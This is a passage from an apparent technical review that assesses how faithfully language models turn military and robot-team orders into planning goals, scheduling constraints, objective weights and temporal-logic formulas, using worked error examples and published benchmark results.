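These numbers don't measure how faithfully the plans followed the commander's intent. The order was to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective called Lion East. The scoring rules described in the paper reward crossing bridges and destroying enemies, but give no points for taking Lion East. The human feedback was the same two messages every time, one of which told both aviation units to attack the enemy aviation unit. The researchers could have counted how many revised plans obeyed that instruction, but they published only an illustration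 of one plan that did.

In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) object that tools like COA-GPT return plans without testing how likely those plans are to break a stated limit. They calculate that a plan must complete at least 59 runs without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it breaks a limit no more than 5 per cent of the time.

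*Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) describes HIVE, a system that lets one player command up to 2,000 simulated soldiers. The researchers built it with funding from the Swiss defence procurement agency. The language model writes a plan in steps. Each step has an objective, a list of steps that must finish first, and groups of units. Each group has a destination and a "behaviour tree", a set of fixed rules that each unit follows according to what it can see. Software rejects plans with invalid grammar or unknown units.

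The researchers tested five kinds of task with ten wordings each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 19 of the 50 battles, the most of the nine models in the main test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 26 in a later trial. Only one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 50 plans was invalid, so structural errors explain almost none of its failures. It won nine of the ten battles in which the player marked a route on the map, but only two of the ten in which the player asked for as many squads "as you think necessary" to cover the middle of the battlefield. A loss doesn't necessarily mean the model mistranslated the order, since it may have faithfully translated a bad one.

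There is better evidence that the player's guidance affected the plans. When the researchers replaced it with a general request to find a good strategy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped winning two kinds of battle that it had sometimes won before. But the plan and the result could also change drastically between the ten versions of each order, which a commander would regard as identical. The versions differed in details such as "make a plan" or "design a plan", and "north" or "top".

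The model's explanations were not always reliable either. In one battle, it told the player that there were ten bridges to defend, five on one river and four on the other, then correctly divided the army among the nine that existed. This mistake was harmless because it affected only the explanation, but a player who checks a plan by reading the model's summary could miss an error in the plan itself.

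## Tasks and deadlines written for planners and schedulers

Task lists are usually easier to formalise than strategies because they name the jobs, their order and the time allowed. A language model grounds the list's words, then writes the jobs as goals or variables and the order and time limits as constraints.

In PDDL, this information goes into two files. The domain file describes the types of object and the available actions, and engineers usually write it once. The problem file lists the objects in one particular situation, the starting conditions and the goal. In some studies the model writes only the goal, and in others it writes the whole problem file.

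### Planning goals from GPT-3.5 onwards

In *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (2023), Xie, Yu and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3.5 a PDDL domain, an English instruction and usually one worked example, and asked for the goal in PDDL. The 20 task types involved stacking coloured blocks or handling household objects. The researchers measured faithfulness directly by checking each goal against the instruction, without simulating a robot.

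When the instruction spelled everything out, the models got 98.7 per cent of goals right in the blocks tasks and 100 per cent in the household tasks. They could also use general knowledge to fill gaps in an instruction, and got "Set the table for two persons" right every time.

GPT-3.5 made more errors with numbers and spatial relations. It wrote the correct goal for moving an object to "the box with two books" in 96 per cent of cases, but in only 74 per cent when the box held three. It succeeded in 53 per cent of cases when it had to work out which sofa held a book that was in a box inside another box, and in 19 per cent when the blocks had to be in stacks sorted by colour. It also tended to put blocks in the wrong order if the instruction listed them from top to bottom, and it sometimes specified two stacks instead of four because the worked example had two.

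GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but newer models still make one of its mistakes. When researchers told GPT-3.5 to put two oranges on the table in a world that contained none, it invented two. It also accepted an instruction about a "sliced plate", although it answered correctly when they asked whether a plate can be sliced.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested this tendency in six models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Employees of a game-testing company wrote 90 goals. Half could not be expressed in the planner's domain, and the correct response to those was to say so. The models were right 92 to 96 per cent of the time. An expert reviewed any goal that differed from the reference answer, so this score also measures faithfulness.

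The published scores work out to 33 mistakes in 540 answers. In 18 of these, the model wrote a goal for a request that the domain could not express, and in nine it refused a request that it could have translated. The model wrote many more false goals until the researchers revised the prompt to include reasons why a request might be impossible. A model that translates orders probably needs a similar way to decline.

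Goals leave out many of a mission's numbers, such as how much charge each drone has at the start. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the whole problem file and compared each result with a reference. Classical problems, which have no durations or quantities, are close to solved. In the domains where the researchers could test whether two files meant the same thing, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a file equivalent to the reference in all 240 runs, after up to two rounds of repair.

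The results were much less clear for problems with durations, quantities and something to minimise. Opus 4.7's files passed every automatic check in at least 93 per cent of cases but matched the reference in at most 25 per cent. GPT-5.5's matched it in at most 13 per cent. A mismatch isn't always an error, because two files can describe the same task in different ways. But Rosa and colleagues found missing objectives and incomplete starting quantities among the failures. Either could change a plan without stopping the planner.

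One of the automatic checks was a second opinion from a language model. The researchers reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand and found 11 wrong. Three of the 12 files it had approved misstated the task. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini for this check, and a stronger model might do better.

### From a task list to equations

Scheduling problems often suit equations better than PDDL, because the planner has to choose which robot does each job and when. *Automatic MILP Model Construction for Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Scheduling* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes these equations for robots making aircraft skins. The manufacturing process has awkward time limits, such as having to start riveting before the adhesive loses its strength and let a weld cool before grinding.

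The researchers used models small enough to run on a company's own server because manufacturers don't want to send production data to a cloud service. A military unit could want local models for the same reason, and also because of the unreliable communications that the Pentagon's Orchestrator guidance warns about.

The system's knowledge base contains the standard mixed-integer linear program (MILP) for flexible job-shop scheduling. In this problem, each task consists of subtasks in a fixed order, and several robots may be able to do each subtask. The objective is to finish the last task as early as possible. The equations assign each subtask to one robot and prevent a robot from doing two subtasks at once.

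The model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B uses this formulation as a guide as it reads the description of the job and adds variables and equations for any special limits. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, then converts the equations into a program for Gurobi, a commercial solver. Peng and colleagues trained the smaller model on 494 verified examples, selected from more than 10,000 they had generated. This raised its accuracy from about 5 to 90 per cent.

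| Constraint | Text to equations | Equations to code |
|---|---|---|
| Start no earlier than a given time | 100% | 100% |
| Finish by a deadline | 100% | 70% |
| Start within a time window | 100% | 100% |
| Wait at least a given time between subtasks | 50% | 100% |
| Wait at most a given time between subtasks | 60% | 70% |
| Finish two tasks together | 80% | 100% |
| Average | 82% | 90% |

The paper numbers the constraints in its results, and the table is based on the assumption that these numbers follow the order of the paper's earlier list. Two other local models averaged only 28 and 32 per cent on the first step, even with the knowledge base.

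Peng and colleagues tested the two steps separately and did not report a combined accuracy. If mistakes in one step are independent of mistakes in the other, both steps would handle about 74 per cent of constraints correctly, but only 42 per cent of maximum-wait constraints. Every score is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per constraint, so small differences between scores mean little.

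The paper doesn't describe what was wrong with the faulty equations. Minimum and maximum waits would be easy to confuse because in the paper's notation they differ mainly in the direction of an inequality sign. Reversing the sign would turn "let the weld cool for at least ten minutes" into "start grinding within ten minutes".

These scores come closer to measuring faithfulness than success in a simulator would, because they rate the translation itself. But Peng and colleagues don't explain how they judged equations correct, and they tested the code by running it on a benchmark case, which can miss semantic errors.

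### A deadline and a precedence constraint

A precedence constraint requires one subtask to finish before the next begins. The knowledge base includes an equation for this. The paper states deadlines only in words, but in the same notation the two constraints are:

```
Precedence:  B[i,j] + P[i,j] <= B[i,j+1]
Deadline:    B[i,n] + P[i,n] <= D[i]
```

B[i,j] is when subtask j of task i begins, and P[i,j] is how long that subtask takes on the chosen robot. The last subtask is n, and D[i] is the deadline for task i.

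Suppose that at 13:00 a commander orders: "Survey the bridge with a drone, then get the ground robot across by 14:00." The survey takes 20 minutes and the crossing takes 15. If "survey" and "cross" are the starting times in minutes after 13:00, the constraints are easy to write correctly, and almost as easy to get wrong:

```
             Correct                 Solvable but wrong
Precedence   survey + 20 <= cross    survey <= cross
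Deadline     cross + 15 <= 60        cross <= 60
```

Both errors leave out a duration. With the wrong precedence constraint, the ground robot only has to wait until the survey has started. A solver that minimises the finishing time will start both jobs at 13:00, so that the mission ends at 13:20 instead of 13:35. It will return this plan as optimal, even though the plan sends the robot onto a bridge that the drone hasn't finished surveying.

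The wrong deadline constraint requires the robot to start crossing by 14:00, but the order says it must finish crossing by then. On most days, either version gets the robot across at 13:35, provided the precedence constraint is correct.

But if the drone isn't available until 13:35, the survey ends at 13:55 and the robot can't be across before 14:10. The correct program will report that no plan meets the deadline, so the commander can decide whether to skip the survey or accept a late arrival. The wrong one will return the late plan as if it were acceptable.

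Peng and colleagues' final test could easily miss the deadline error. Domain experts first confirmed that the system had recognised release times (the earliest permitted starts) and deadlines, and written correct constraints for them. The researchers then ran the generated code on ten cases, and each schedule finished as early as the best solution. This is good evidence that the basic scheduling model works, but a deadline with plenty of slack doesn't affect the finishing time. The cases also share their names, la01 to la10, with well-known scheduling benchmarks that ordinarily contain no deadlines.

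The factory model would need changes before it could schedule drones. It treats robots' travel time between tasks as negligible, which is reasonable in a workshop but not for drones searching distant villages. Its reliance on a knowledge base may transfer better, because some standard military missions, like factory scheduling problems, probably keep the same basic structure while details change.

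### Giving the model less or more to write

Another way to reduce errors is to give the model less to write. *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for construction sites in which engineers write the integer program in advance. When a person reports a change, such as a rainstorm that stops outdoor work, the model updates only the program's constraints and parameters. The best models extracted these with more than 97 per cent accuracy. That figure isn't directly comparable with Peng and colleagues' 82 per cent, because it measures translation rather than success in simulation and the task is narrower than writing new equations. The engineers also have to anticipate the kinds of change people will report.

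At the other extreme, Saha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling*, had GPT-4 write the schedule itself and a second model repair it. In one test, GPT-4's schedule for building a wall ran the robot's battery down to zero. Three models each repaired it by adding a charging stop, but in Llama 4's version the robot could still reach the charger with no charge left. A hard constraint on the battery reserve would have ruled that out. The researchers measured whether schedules were feasible and how closely the repaired version resembled the original draft, but neither measure shows whether the schedule was faithful to the instruction.

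### Deciding what to do and who does it

Planning for a robot team requires deciding which robot does each job as well as what the jobs are. *LaMMA-P* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to break an instruction into subtasks, assign them to robots and write a separate PDDL problem for each robot. A conventional planner solves these problems, and the language model combines the results.

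The researchers tested teams of two to four robots on 70 tasks in a simulated house. The system succeeded on 93 per cent of "compound" tasks, which have two to four subtasks, and 77 per cent of "complex" tasks, which have at least six and may require robots with different skills. It succeeded on 45 per cent of the tasks with deliberately vague instructions. A task counted as a success if the house ended in the required state. The software also checked the format and structure of the PDDL files, but the researchers didn't measure whether the files accurately represented the instructions.

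Kawabe and Takano (2026), in *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, raised these success rates to 95, 84 and 60 per cent, also with GPT-4o. Their system revises its prompts when planning fails. In one example, a robot couldn't put a tomato in a closed fridge, so the system added a reminder to the prompt to open the fridge first. The robot that opened it then blocked the way, so the system added another reminder to move aside. This method can't correct a wrong goal that still leads to a valid plan. Kawabe and Takano also measured only the outcome in simulation.

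Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PIP-LLM*, object to splitting an instruction into jobs before considering what the robots can do. For example, "Put five apples in the fridge" looks like five jobs, but some robots may be able to carry two apples at once. Their system uses PDDL to plan what the team must do and integer programming to assign the work to individual robots.

GPT-4o first writes one PDDL problem for the whole team, without mentioning individual robots. If software finds a fault in the problem or its solution, the model tries again, up to a fixed limit. The planner returns a list of team actions, such as opening a fridge or storing an apple. Conventional code then works out which actions depend on earlier ones and which can happen at the same time. Finally, an integer program chooses the robots for each action:

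```
Minimise    first the largest c[i] * x[i], then the sum of c[i] * x[i]
Subject to  Q x >= Y
            x[i] = 0 or 1
```

Here x[i] is 1 if robot i takes part, and c[i] is the distance it would travel. Q lists the robots' skills, and Y lists the skills the action requires. Two robots that can each lift one unit can therefore share a load of two. Beyond this requirement, the program doesn't score how well a robot suits a task. A user's preference, such as keeping robot 0 away from a certain product, becomes an extra constraint.

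Because the program assigns one action at a time, it can choose the nearest robot now and leave a long journey for later. It also doesn't handle deadlines. Peng and colleagues' equations do, but they ignore travel. A drone mission would usually need to account for both.

Shi and colleagues compared PIP-LLM with LaMMA-P and an older system, SMART-LLM, which doesn't use PDDL. They used 89 household tasks, adapted partly from LaMMA-P's, and ran all three systems with GPT-4o. The figures in brackets are the highest and average travel costs per robot:

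| System | Compound tasks | Complex tasks | Vague tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-LLM | 93% (5.3, 4.3) | 87% (5.8, 4.5) | 68% (6.0, 4.8) |
| LaMMA-P | 93% (6.3, 5.0) | 78% (7.0, 5.8) | 52% (7.0, 5.5) |
| SMART-LLM | 71% (6.3, 5.3) | 26% (7.3, 6.0) | 0% |

When the language model assigned the robots instead of the integer program, success rates stayed the same, but the highest travel cost on complex tasks rose from 5.8 to 7.0. Success depended far more on the software checks, without which PIP-LLM completed only 43 per cent of complex tasks.

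In a second simulation, 12 robots moved products between warehouse shelves. The researchers ran each of ten commands ten times, and PIP-LLM succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of the runs, depending on the command. On the simplest command, the only one the older systems completed, the longest journey was 33.0 metres with PIP-LLM and 40.3 metres with the older systems, assuming that the paper swapped the "maximum" and "average" labels for these figures.

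PIP-LLM did worst on two commands with deliberate spelling mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes treated "prodcut3" as a new product and added it to the PDDL problem, much as GPT-3.5 had invented oranges. Because the model declared the misspelled name, the error was semantic instead of structural. A check that compares every object in the file with the warehouse's inventory could catch this error.

Shi and colleagues judged success by comparing the final state with one that a person had specified for the command. This tests whether the system reached the expected result, but not whether it respected limits along the way. One warehouse command barred robot 0 from moving product 1 between shelves, and PIP-LLM succeeded in 90 per cent of the runs. The researchers checked only where the products ended up, so a run could count as a success even if robot 0 had moved product 1. By the same test, a drone mission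 to the river villages could count as a success even if the drone flew through the hospital's airspace on the way.

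## Priorities written as weights and cost terms

Deadlines and no-fly zones appear in the written order, so a reader can look for them in the formal problem, but the weight on a priority usually doesn't. The river-villages order, for example, says "first" without giving a number. Some recent systems use a language model to help choose these weights.

### What a weight of 0.7 means

Suppose a commander wants drones to avoid exposure to enemy observation, and also to avoid flying further than necessary. A model gives exposure a weight of 0.7 and distance a weight of 0.3, which looks like a fair reading. The planner has two plans to choose from:

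| | Exposure | Distance | Cost with distance in metres | Cost with distance in kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 minutes | 6,000 m | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6,000 = 1,807 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 |
| Plan 2 | 30 minutes | 5,000 m | 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,521 | 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 22.5 |

The planner picks the plan with the lower cost. It chooses plan 1 if distance is in kilometres, but plan 2, which exposes the drones for three times as long as plan 1, if distance is in metres. The weights are the same in both cases, and neither version produces an error message.

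The ratio of the weights sets the longest detour the planner will add to avoid a minute of exposure. Dividing 0.7 by 0.3 gives a limit of 2.33 metres in the first version and 2.33 kilometres in the second. Plan 1 adds 1,000 metres and saves 20 minutes of exposure, or 50 metres per minute, so a commander who would accept a 50-metre detour to avoid a minute of exposure should prefer it. Most commanders could probably say how long a detour they would accept, but few could tell whether exposure deserves a weight of 0.7 or 0.6, and the Risk players seem to have disagreed about what such numbers mean.

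A common remedy is to rescale each quantity so that the best available plan scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Plan 1 then has a weighted score of 0.3 and plan 2 has 0.7, so the planner chooses plan 1. But the result now depends on which plans are compared. Suppose the planner also considers plan 3, which is as long as plan 2 but has 110 minutes of exposure. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the exposure scale so much that plan 2's weighted score falls to 0.14. Plan 1's stays at 0.3, so the planner switches to plan 2. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the scales in advance, although their choice of scale then affects the exchange rate as much as the weights do.

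The problem also arises in training language models. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists "scale sensitivity" among the faults of summing weighted rewards.

Another option is to minimise exposure first and use distance only to break ties, much as PIP-LLM does with its two measures of travel cost. This needs no weights, and the units don't matter. However, the planner would accept a detour of any length to save one second of exposure.

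### Scores from the model, weights from engineers

In Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2025), in *FLEET*, the model supplies some of the numbers but not the trade-off between them. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, first have a language model break an instruction into tasks, with durations and any required order. A second prompt describes each robot and asks how well it suits each task, on a scale from 0 to 1. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) then chooses the assignments and starting times:

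```
Minimise   alpha  * (finishing time of the last task)
         + beta   * (sum of the robots' finishing times)
         + lambda * (sum of c[i,j] for each task j assigned to robot i)

where      c[i,j] = 1 / (1 + gamma * f[i,j]) + tau * travel[i,j]
```

Here f[i,j] is the model's score for robot i on task j, and a higher score lowers that assignment's cost. The model doesn't set alpha, beta, lambda, gamma or tau, so engineers decide how to weigh a robot's suitability against an earlier finish, although the paper gives no values.

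This seems a sensible division of work, because a model can estimate a robot's suitability from its description, while the right trade-off depends on the mission. But the trade-off stays fixed, so if an operator added "speed matters more than anything today", nothing in the published design would raise alpha.

FLEET also rescales the scores for each task across the robots, so that the best robot gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In a team of two, this discards how much better one robot is. If the model scores the robots 0.82 and 0.80, the scheduler receives 1 and 0, as it would for 0.95 and 0.05. With gamma at 1 and travel ignored, the lower-scoring robot's cost is then twice the other's. The scheduler could therefore delay the mission to use a robot that scored only 0.02 higher.

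Rivera and colleagues tested teams of two in PARTNR, a benchmark of simulated household tasks that checks whether the robots achieved each instruction's goals and respected its constraints. They averaged the results from GPT-4o and a small open model, gpt-oss-20b:

| Version | Tasks in any order | Robots with different abilities | Tasks in a required order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP and model's scores | 56% | 67% | 53% | 59% |
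| Auction and model's scores | 56% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| MILP only | 41% | 27% | 49% | 39% |
| Neither | 32% | 25% | 26% | 28% |

In the auction version, robots bid for tasks instead of following a schedule from the MILP. SMART-LLM, the older system that PIP-LLM also outperformed, averaged 57 per cent, so FLEET's overall lead over it was small.

The scores helped most when the robots had different abilities, raising success from 27 to 67 per cent. This is slightly odd, because the MILP also has a hard constraint that bars robots from tasks they can't do. If it had worked reliably, that constraint should have prevented most of the bad assignments without the scores. The scores may therefore have prevented many assignments that the constraint should have blocked. Relying on the scores for this would be risky in the field, because the scheduler could still make a bad assignment to save time.

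The researchers also tried FLEET on two Boston Dynamics Spot robots, one with a thermal camera and the other able to answer questions about what it saw. The robots had to inspect a bucket of ice and a heat pad under a traffic cone, and only one robot could be at each place at a time. Rivera and colleagues report a shorter mission than with PARTNR's planner, but give no figures. The trial was also an easy test of the scores, since only one robot could do each type of inspection.

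### Weights written by the model

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI–Driven UAV Network Deployment*, go further and have GPT-4-turbo write the utility functions and their weights. (A utility function is an objective that each drone tries to maximise.) The drones provide wireless coverage to people on the ground. They first decide which drones should link to each other, then choose their positions, transmission power and users:

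```
Links:       maximise  - eta1 * links - eta2 * interference
                       - eta3 * communication energy
Deployment:  maximise  psi1 * throughput - psi2 * energy - psi3 * delay
```

The model receives details such as the drones' positions, the distribution of users and the energy budget. It also draws on research papers and records of earlier weights. A network manager states the aims and can ask for revised weights until satisfied.

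Software then tests the weights against three conditions. The network must stay connected, so that any drone can reach any other, and it must respect the energy limits. The weights must also be consistent, meaning that when one drone changes its behaviour, the change in its own utility equals the change in the network's total utility. Consistency lets the drones settle into a stable arrangement while each pursues its own utility. If the weights fail, the system returns to earlier valid weights and records the failure.

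These checks can show that the system is able to use the weights without breaking its stated limits, but they are much weaker evidence that the weights match the manager's priorities. The paper's consistency proof holds for any weights, so that check could catch a badly formed utility function but could not distinguish weights that strongly favour throughput from weights that strongly favour saving energy. The connectivity and energy checks rule out more weights but still leave a wide choice. For example, if the manager wanted the batteries to last all night and the model's weights favoured throughput, the network could stay connected and within its energy budget while using far more power than the manager intended.

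Falling back on the earlier weights has a similar limitation, because they were valid for an earlier situation, when the manager may have wanted something else. A manager who doesn't know about the fallback could assume that the drones are following the new instructions.

In a simulation with 10 drones and 20 users in an area 10 kilometres square, Tang and colleagues' system beat four other algorithms, improving throughput by about 8.4 per cent, using the least energy and having the shortest delays. But the researchers didn't compare the weights the language model set with weights set by hand, so the improvement could have come entirely from the new optimisation method. Their only separate test of the language-model component measured how precisely it retrieved relevant text.

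Neural network weights are much easier to test than weights that express priorities. In *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights* (Hsu and Yen, 2026), a language model writes the parameters of a neural network that controls a drone. The drone adopts them only if its score over ten simulated episodes rises by at least 1 per cent. This test works because the researchers had already decided what the score should measure. Weights that express priorities define the score, so a higher score can't show that they are right.

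### A label instead of a number

*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents OATH, a system that plans deliveries for ground robots and drones and accepts remarks during the mission. A language model turns each remark into a typed update, which can add a task, report an obstacle or change a task's priority. To change a priority, the model returns only the task's label and the word "high". Ordinary planning software, rather than the model, then adjusts the weight of the cluster containing that task.

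With this design, engineers can choose the size of the adjustment in advance and test it. The operator can also check the update easily, because the interface shows the model's interpretation for confirmation before the planner acts on it. However, the vocabulary is very limited. "High" is the only level in the published prompts, so an operator can't make a task less urgent or rank two urgent ones. The paper doesn't specify how large an adjustment "high" produces, or whether it means before everything else or merely sooner. Adjusting a whole cluster may also bring forward nearby tasks that nobody mentioned.

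Li and colleagues tested the model, which they don't name, on 90 instructions, 30 for each type of update, some clear and others deliberately vague. The model identified the right type for 83, including 29 of the 30 priority changes. It misclassified "Something else probably needs to be handled now" as a new task, an understandable error. In practice, OATH asks for clarification when an instruction is this vague. The researchers recorded only the type of update, so raising the priority of the wrong task would have counted as correct.

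They also simulated missions with four robots and 25 tasks, running each condition five times. Changing a priority partway through made the total time and number of steps more variable, and sometimes noticeably higher. This is unsurprising, because a robot may have to abandon its route. But neither measure shows whether the urgent task finished earlier, which was the purpose of the instruction. In one illustrated run, a ground robot went to a distant task first after that task's priority rose. The researchers later tried OATH on four real wheeled robots, but only with a new obstacle and a new task.

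In a study with eight users, the planner took no more than tens of milliseconds to respond to a priority change. Almost all of the system's delay came from the language model.

### Comparing the weights with a person's choices

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tests weights more directly, although for only one robot. Language models turned people's remarks into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, speed, distance from objects and distance from people. The researchers compared these with weights they had written themselves for 27 indoor scenes, so the errors don't measure agreement with the speakers. The average error ranged from 0.10 for Mistral Large 2.1 to 0.44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o at 0.14. These are old models, so newer ones may do better. In a separate study, 24 people rated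 the models' rules and explanations, but didn't see a robot act on the resulting weights.

In trials with a real robot in a home kitchen, a preference for efficiency shortened the average route from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, because the researchers had defined efficiency as taking a short path. But the average speed also fell, from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip would take about 33 seconds instead of 14, so someone who asked for efficiency to save time would have got a slower trip. *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs* (2026) makes a related point about training speech models, where the trade-off a person requests and the weight that controls training "need not coincide".

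One way to get steadier weights is to have the model compare priorities two at a time. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Doc2AHP* (2026) both use this method, and *Doc2AHP* does so partly because numbers that models produce directly are unstable. If exposure is three times as important as distance, and distance is twice as important as energy, exposure should be about six times as important as energy. A "consistency ratio" below 0.1 means that the comparisons roughly agree with each other, but a model that had every priority backwards could still be perfectly consistent. *Doc2AHP* also warns that adjusting comparisons to pass this test can distort what an expert meant.

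*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) calls the translation of intent into numbers "inherently lossy" and argues for giving robot teams their objectives in language. That may preserve more of what the person said, but whatever interprets the words must still weigh the same priorities against each other to choose between plans, and it may not leave explicit weights that anyone can inspect.

A better test is whether the objective ranks plans as the person does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure of this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of outcomes, and software checks whether the objective prefers the same one in each pair. Without ties, the coefficient is:

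```
(pairs in agreement - pairs in disagreement) / all pairs
```

The score runs from -1 to 1. If the commander prefers plan 1 to plan 2, the objective with distance in metres scores -1 on that pair, and the one with distance in kilometres scores 1. The commander doesn't need to know about weights or units.

In a study of 11 machine-learning practitioners, access to the coefficient made them 41 per cent more successful at choosing objectives that led to good behaviour. The study was small and its participants were used to designing objectives, but commanders may still find comparing plans more natural than setting weights. A comparison gives no information about the exchange rate, though, if one plan is both shorter and less exposed than the other, because that plan will rank first under any positive weights.

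## Missions written as temporal logic formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) suits orders such as "survey the bridge before anyone crosses it" because a formula can describe the whole course of a mission, including what must not happen along the way. The robots' final positions wouldn't show whether they surveyed the bridge first. The order is also a strict requirement, whereas weights would let a planner trade it against other priorities.

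### "Visit A before B"

LTL treats a mission as a sequence of moments. At each moment, every proposition (a basic statement about the world) is either true or false. In this example, a is true whenever a robot is at place A, and b whenever a robot is at place B. The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and", and four operators refer to time:

- F a ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later moment.
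- G a ("always"): a is true now and at every later moment.
- X a ("next"): a is true at the next moment.
- b U a ("until"): a is true now or at some later moment, and b is true at every moment before that.

"Visit A before B" has at least two plausible translations:

```
Strict:   (¬b U a) ∧ F b
Loose:    F(a ∧ F b)
```

The strict formula bars every robot from B until one has reached A, and requires a visit to B at some point. The loose formula requires a visit to A and a visit to B at the same moment or later. It doesn't restrict what happens before the visit to A.

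| Visits | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | satisfied | satisfied |
| B, A | broken | broken |
| B, A, B | broken | satisfied |
| A and B at the same moment | satisfied | satisfied |

In the sequence B, A, B, the first visit makes b true while a is still false, which violates ¬b U a whatever the robot does afterwards. The second and third visits still satisfy the loose formula, whatever came before them. Menghi and colleagues' formula for the kitchen and the office has the same gap.

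Every sequence that satisfies the strict formula also satisfies the loose one. If a translator writes the loose formula by mistake, the error cannot make the mission infeasible, so no one will be alerted by the planner failing to find a plan. A planner that minimises distance will pass through B before reaching A if the shortest route to A runs through B. In the bridge example, a vehicle could cross, wait for the survey and then cross again.

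The last row of the table matters for teams because two robots can visit A and B at the same time. Both formulas accept simultaneous visits as "A before B". A third formula, (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)) ∧ F b, rules them out.

Planning software commonly converts a formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages that tracks the robots' progress through the mission. The strict formula's automaton starts at "waiting for A", and if the robots visit B first, it moves to a stage from which they can't complete the mission. In the loose version, visiting B first leaves the automaton at the same stage. The planner looks for movements that bring the automaton to a finishing stage.

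The loose formula is a common and often fair translation of "then". The training data in *NL2HLTL2PLAN* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also use it for "before", as in "task 1.1 should be completed before task 1.2". This probably does little harm for jobs that robots do once, such as putting a plate in a dishwasher, but it could matter for places that a robot passes through repeatedly.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of events, but it can express "by 14:00" or "a fifth of its battery" only if engineers define a proposition for each. Signal temporal logic, a related language, handles times and measured quantities directly.

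### From sentence to formula

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides translation into steps that researchers often test separately. In one of its warehouse examples, a robot must always be doing at least one of three things: dropping off "the long chair" at the loading dock, waiting, or looking for "the glass for alcoholic beverage".

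1. Lifting finds the phrases that stand for propositions and replaces them with the placeholders prop_1, prop_2 and prop_3. The order now requires one or more of the placeholders to be true at each moment.
2. Translation turns the result into a formula, G(prop_1 ∨ prop_2 ∨ prop_3), where ∨ means "or".
3. Grounding links each placeholder to something the robot knows. Here, the three become deliver(bench, loading_dock), idle and search(wine_glass).

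Researchers also score the result in several ways. Exact match compares the text of the formula with a reference answer. It would mark ¬F h as wrong if the reference were G ¬h, although both mean that h never happens. Logical equivalence is fairer because it uses software to check whether the two formulas accept the same sequences of events. But a formula made of placeholders can pass this test even if the system hasn't identified which object "the long chair" is. Grounded equivalence also requires the formula to use the right names.

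Another method tests the formula on one sequence that follows the commander's order and one that violates it. How well this works depends on the sequences chosen. If the test uses A, B as the valid sequence and B, A as the invalid one, the strict and loose formulas both pass, so the test can't distinguish them.

### How far scores fall with grounding

VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English and colleagues, covers traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. NL2TL, a system from 2023, got every formula right in all three settings when given sentences that already contained the correct placeholders. When small GPT models did the lifting and grounding, its scores fell to 60.1, 54.4 and 46.2 per cent.

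Even these scores may be too high. They are almost identical to the share of formulas that classified both example sequences correctly, yet the best grounding method identified every proposition correctly in only 13 per cent of the warehouse sentences, so some formulas with wrong names probably passed. The models were also weak by current standards; the best was GPT-4.1-mini.

Much of the same group then built *GinSign* to fix the problem and tested it on the same benchmark (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025). GinSign gives a small language model a list of what the robots can do and which objects and places exist. The model first chooses an action from four to seven options, then chooses objects or places of the type that action needs. If the action is "deliver", for example, it considers only items for the first slot and only locations for the second.

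The table shows logical equivalence before and after grounding counts:

| Setting | NL2TL | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 98.7% → 60.1% | 100% → 73.6% | 100% → 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 95.0% → 54.4% | 100% → 59.0% | 100% → 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 99.0% → 46.2% | 100% → 38.8% | 100% → 95.0% |

Lang2LTL, another system from 2023, grounds a phrase by finding the most similar name in a database. This method works badly in the warehouse because the sentences often describe objects in words unlike their official names.

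Because GinSign chooses from a list, it can't invent objects, as GPT-3.5 did when it added two oranges to a world without any. But it has no option for "none of these", so if an order named a village missing from the list, GinSign would presumably pick another place. It also had the advantage of being trained on the same three settings it was tested on. When the researchers left search and rescue out of the training data, it still classified 97 per cent of actions correctly, but its F1 score, another measure of accuracy, fell from 100 to 55, which suggests that it did badly on the rarer actions. GinSign can't yet ground numbers or time limits, and the list of names has to stay fixed while it works.

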